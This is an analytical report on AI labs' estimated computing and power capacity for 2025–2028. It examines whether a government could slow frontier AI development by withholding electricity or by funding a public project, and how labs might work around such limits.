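Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the computing capacity of five labs in December 2025. OpenAI disclosed its own power capacity and, in a memo to investors, estimated Anthropic's. The table's power figures for the other labs are calculated from Epoch AI's figures for chip efficiency. The last two columns show a scenario, not a forecast by Epoch AI.

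| Lab | H100 equivalents, end of 2025 (90% range) | Power, end of 2025 | Scenario, end of 2026 | Scenario, end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million (1.25–2.19) | 1.9 GW | 4.8 GW | 14.3 GW |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million (1.01–2.55) | 1.6 GW | 4.0 GW | 12.0 GW |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million (0.84–1.72) | 1.4 GW | 3.5 GW | 10.5 GW |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million (0.61–1.64) | 1.1 GW | 2.8 GW | 8.3 GW |
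| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million (0.55–0.70) | 0.7 GW | 1.8 GW | 5.3 GW |
| Total | 6.1 million | 6.7 GW | About 17 GW | About 50 GW |

The scenario assumes that every lab's capacity grows 2.5-fold in 2026 and then triples by the end of 2028. Kim reports in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* that OpenAI's capacity tripled in both 2024 and 2025, and that OpenAI estimated in a memo that Anthropic would have 3 to 4 GW by the end of 2026. Anthropic's own plans are larger, at 5 GW in 2026, 9.5 GW in 2027 and more than 15 GW in 2028, according to *AI*, a newsletter by Parekh (2026). OpenAI plans to have 30 GW by 2030, which would also mean tripling about every two years.

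All these figures are for IT power, so the labs would use more at the meter.

The labs have far more computing power than one of their recent training runs needs. At 40 percent utilization, the chips Anthropic had at the end of 2025 could perform about 4 × 10²⁷ operations in 100 days, or 40 times Kaplan's figure of 10²⁶ operations.

### Stopping the next larger run

Suppose the government wants to prevent any lab from completing a training run of 10²⁷ operations, ten times the compute used to train most 2026 Claude models. The run needs about 0.23 GW on GB200s. If a lab can devote half its power to the run, the government has to keep each lab's total power below about 0.47 GW.

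Refusing new connections would not achieve this, because all five labs already had more than that at the end of 2025. The government would have to cut off more than 14 of the 17 GW that the labs have at the end of 2026 in the scenario. That would mean shutting down running data centers, which might lead to compensation claims and would disrupt services that more than a billion people use.

A much larger training run would be easier to prevent. If a frontier model in 2028 needs 5 GW, as Anthropic forecasts, a lab that could devote half its power to the run would need 10 GW. In the scenario, the government could keep every lab below 10 GW by withholding about 7 GW of planned growth from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, without cutting existing supply.

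But a lab could halve the power it needs by training for 200 days. The government would then have to keep each lab below 5 GW, and so withhold about 25 GW. The longer run would not fully make up for the lost power, because the lab would get its model more than three months later.

### Freezing the labs' growth

To hold the labs at their end-2026 size, the government would have to withhold all 33 GW of power they would otherwise add by the end of 2028. That is about a third of the capacity of all US nuclear reactors.

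The labs could still increase their computing by replacing old chips. At the end of 2025, about half of OpenAI's power went to chips from the H100's generation. Replacing them all with GB200s would give OpenAI about 28 percent more computing from the same electricity. To offset a similar gain at all five labs, the government would have to cut their existing power supply by nearly 4 GW. It would have to cut more if the labs installed chips more efficient than the GB200.

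The government also controls only part of the new supply. OpenAI and Anthropic have leases for more than 10 GW of privately generated power. In November 2026 Anthropic took over orders for more than 1.7 GW of gas generators for $3.4 billion, or about $2,000 per kilowatt, according to *Anthropic buys $3.4bn of gas generators, FT reports* (Stan, 2026).

Suppose the labs get 10 GW of their planned growth from on-site plants and another 2 GW from foreign sites. Refusing every new grid connection would block only the remaining 21 GW, and the labs' total power would still grow by about 70 percent in two years. To stop all growth, the state would also have to restrict air permits, gas supplies or generators, and impose export controls on chips for the foreign sites.

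On-site generation could be much larger than this. *How AI is powered* (2026), by the campaign group Better Data Center Project, counts 177 GW of planned on-site gas capacity for data centers of all kinds. Developers will probably never build much of it, but less than a fifth could supply all 33 GW.

A lab could also get around a freeze by renting existing chips, which wouldn't require applying for a new connection. Epoch AI estimates that the equivalent of about 16 million H100s was in operation worldwide at the end of 2025, so roughly 10 million were outside the five labs. Those would use about 10 GW, and most were in data centers that already had power.

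龙 reports in *IPO前的军备竞赛！Anthropic11个月内锁定5170亿美元算力，但仍落后OpenAI* that Anthropic already rents servers from SpaceX, in a deal that either company can cancel with 90 days' notice. To stop such deals, the government would have to regulate who uses a data center, as well as who connects one to the grid. Renting would also raise prices for other customers, and many of the chips are in China or belong to companies that need them.

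### Pushing the labs below the public project

The power a government must withhold to put its own project ahead depends mostly on how large it makes the project. The table uses the 2028 scenario, Epoch AI's typical cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server capacity, and the assumption that the public project has enough chips and staff to use its power as effectively as the labs do.

| Size of the public project | Cost of the project | Power withheld to keep every lab smaller |
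|---|---|---|
| 1 GW | $44 billion | 45 GW, including 12 GW of existing supply |
| 5 GW | $220 billion | 25 GW |
| 10 GW | $440 billion | 7 GW |
| 15 GW | $660 billion | None |

The government therefore gains more by adding a gigawatt to its own project than by denying one to a lab, because the added gigawatt improves its position against all five labs instead of one. Increasing the public project from 5 to 10 GW would reduce the power the government had to withhold by about 18 GW.

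Controlling the grid would also not be enough for a 5 GW project. The government would need to withhold 25 GW, but refusing grid connections would block only 21 GW, so it would have to stop at least another 4 GW of on-site or foreign supply.

If the government spent as much each year as Berg and Ho assumed, it could pay for 15 GW in under three years. But the project would need more than 15 GW at the meter, and the government would still have to build power plants or take supply from someone else.

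### Research and customers need computing too

A lab needs computing for experiments, failed runs and its users as well as for its next training run, so comparing its total power only with the power for one run would be misleading. If a state withheld enough electricity to reduce these other activities, it could slow the lab long before it made the next run impossible.

Labs use a lot of computing for research and development. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, most of it on research and development and less than a third on serving customers, according to Downing (2026), *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI divided its computing about evenly between these two uses in 2025. It also found that most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs.

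A lab short of power could move some of it from customers to research. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives an illustrative example of a lab that uses 64 percent of its computing for work that makes its models more capable and 19 percent to serve customers. If this lab stopped serving customers, it could increase its capabilities work by about 30 percent, or keep that work at its current level after losing roughly a fifth of its power.

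But a lab that turned away its customers would lose its income and have to pay for its chips with investors' money, which investors might not provide for long. Anthropic's computing costs were 58 percent of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to Dina (2026), in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*.

The need for research computing makes a freeze more effective than the size of a single run suggests. If every model needed 40 times as much computing as its training run, a 10²⁷ model would need about 9 GW for 100 days. In the scenario, OpenAI would take nearly 200 days to develop that model if the government froze it at 4.8 GW. The true multiple is unknown, because the figure of 40 comes from comparing Anthropic's whole fleet with the upper limit for most of its runs. Some of the fleet was serving users or training other models, and some experiments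 might have been unnecessary.

A public project would also need to run experiments. It would have fewer customers to serve, so it could put a larger share of its power into research. But the labs would start with years of unpublished results, and the project would have to repeat some of that work or hire people who knew it.

### Which assumption matters most

The table starts from a run of 10²⁷ operations over 100 days on GB200s, with 16-bit numbers, 40 percent utilization and a PUE of 1.1. It changes one assumption at a time.

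| Change | Power needed | Compared with 0.23 GW |
|---|---|---|
| PUE of 1.4 | 0.30 GW | 1.3 times |
| Utilization of 30 percent | 0.31 GW | 1.3 times |
| H100s | 0.41 GW | 1.8 times |
| 8-bit numbers, or a run of 200 days | 0.12 GW | One-half |
| Two years of sixfold efficiency gains | 0.006 GW | One thirty-sixth |
| Computing for research and customers, at 40 times the run | 9.3 GW | 40 times |
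| 2 × 10²⁹ operations, as in Berg and Ho's project | 47 GW | 200 times |

The power needed depends mostly on the number of operations. It is 2,000 times higher for Berg and Ho's figure of 2 × 10²⁹ than for Kaplan's 10²⁶. The building's efficiency has little effect by comparison, and a new generation of chips changes the power needed by less than a factor of two.

Algorithmic progress also keeps reducing the number of operations a lab needs to train a model of a given ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined results from many tests into a single scale of model ability and used it to estimate that this number falls by a factor of about six each year. At that rate, a model that once took 10²⁷ operations to train would take about 3 × 10²⁵ two years later, and its training run would need only 6 MW on GB200s.

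Withholding power might slow this progress, because researchers need large training runs to test some ideas. Kaplan calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. But if a freeze cut the yearly gain from sixfold to threefold, the power needed to reach today's level would still fall to a ninth in two years. A lab could therefore keep improving its models without new electricity, though it would fall behind the frontier if others advanced faster.

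Efficiency gains would help the public project too, if it could discover or copy them, but they would also make smaller competitors harder to stop. In September 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were looking for data centers of only 20 to 30 MW, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers* (Uko, 2026). The labs wanted extra capacity while they waited for larger campuses. One such site full of GB200s could complete a run of about 10²⁶ operations in 100 days, and the site would be too small to fall under Texas's large-load law or PJM's rejected curtailment plan.
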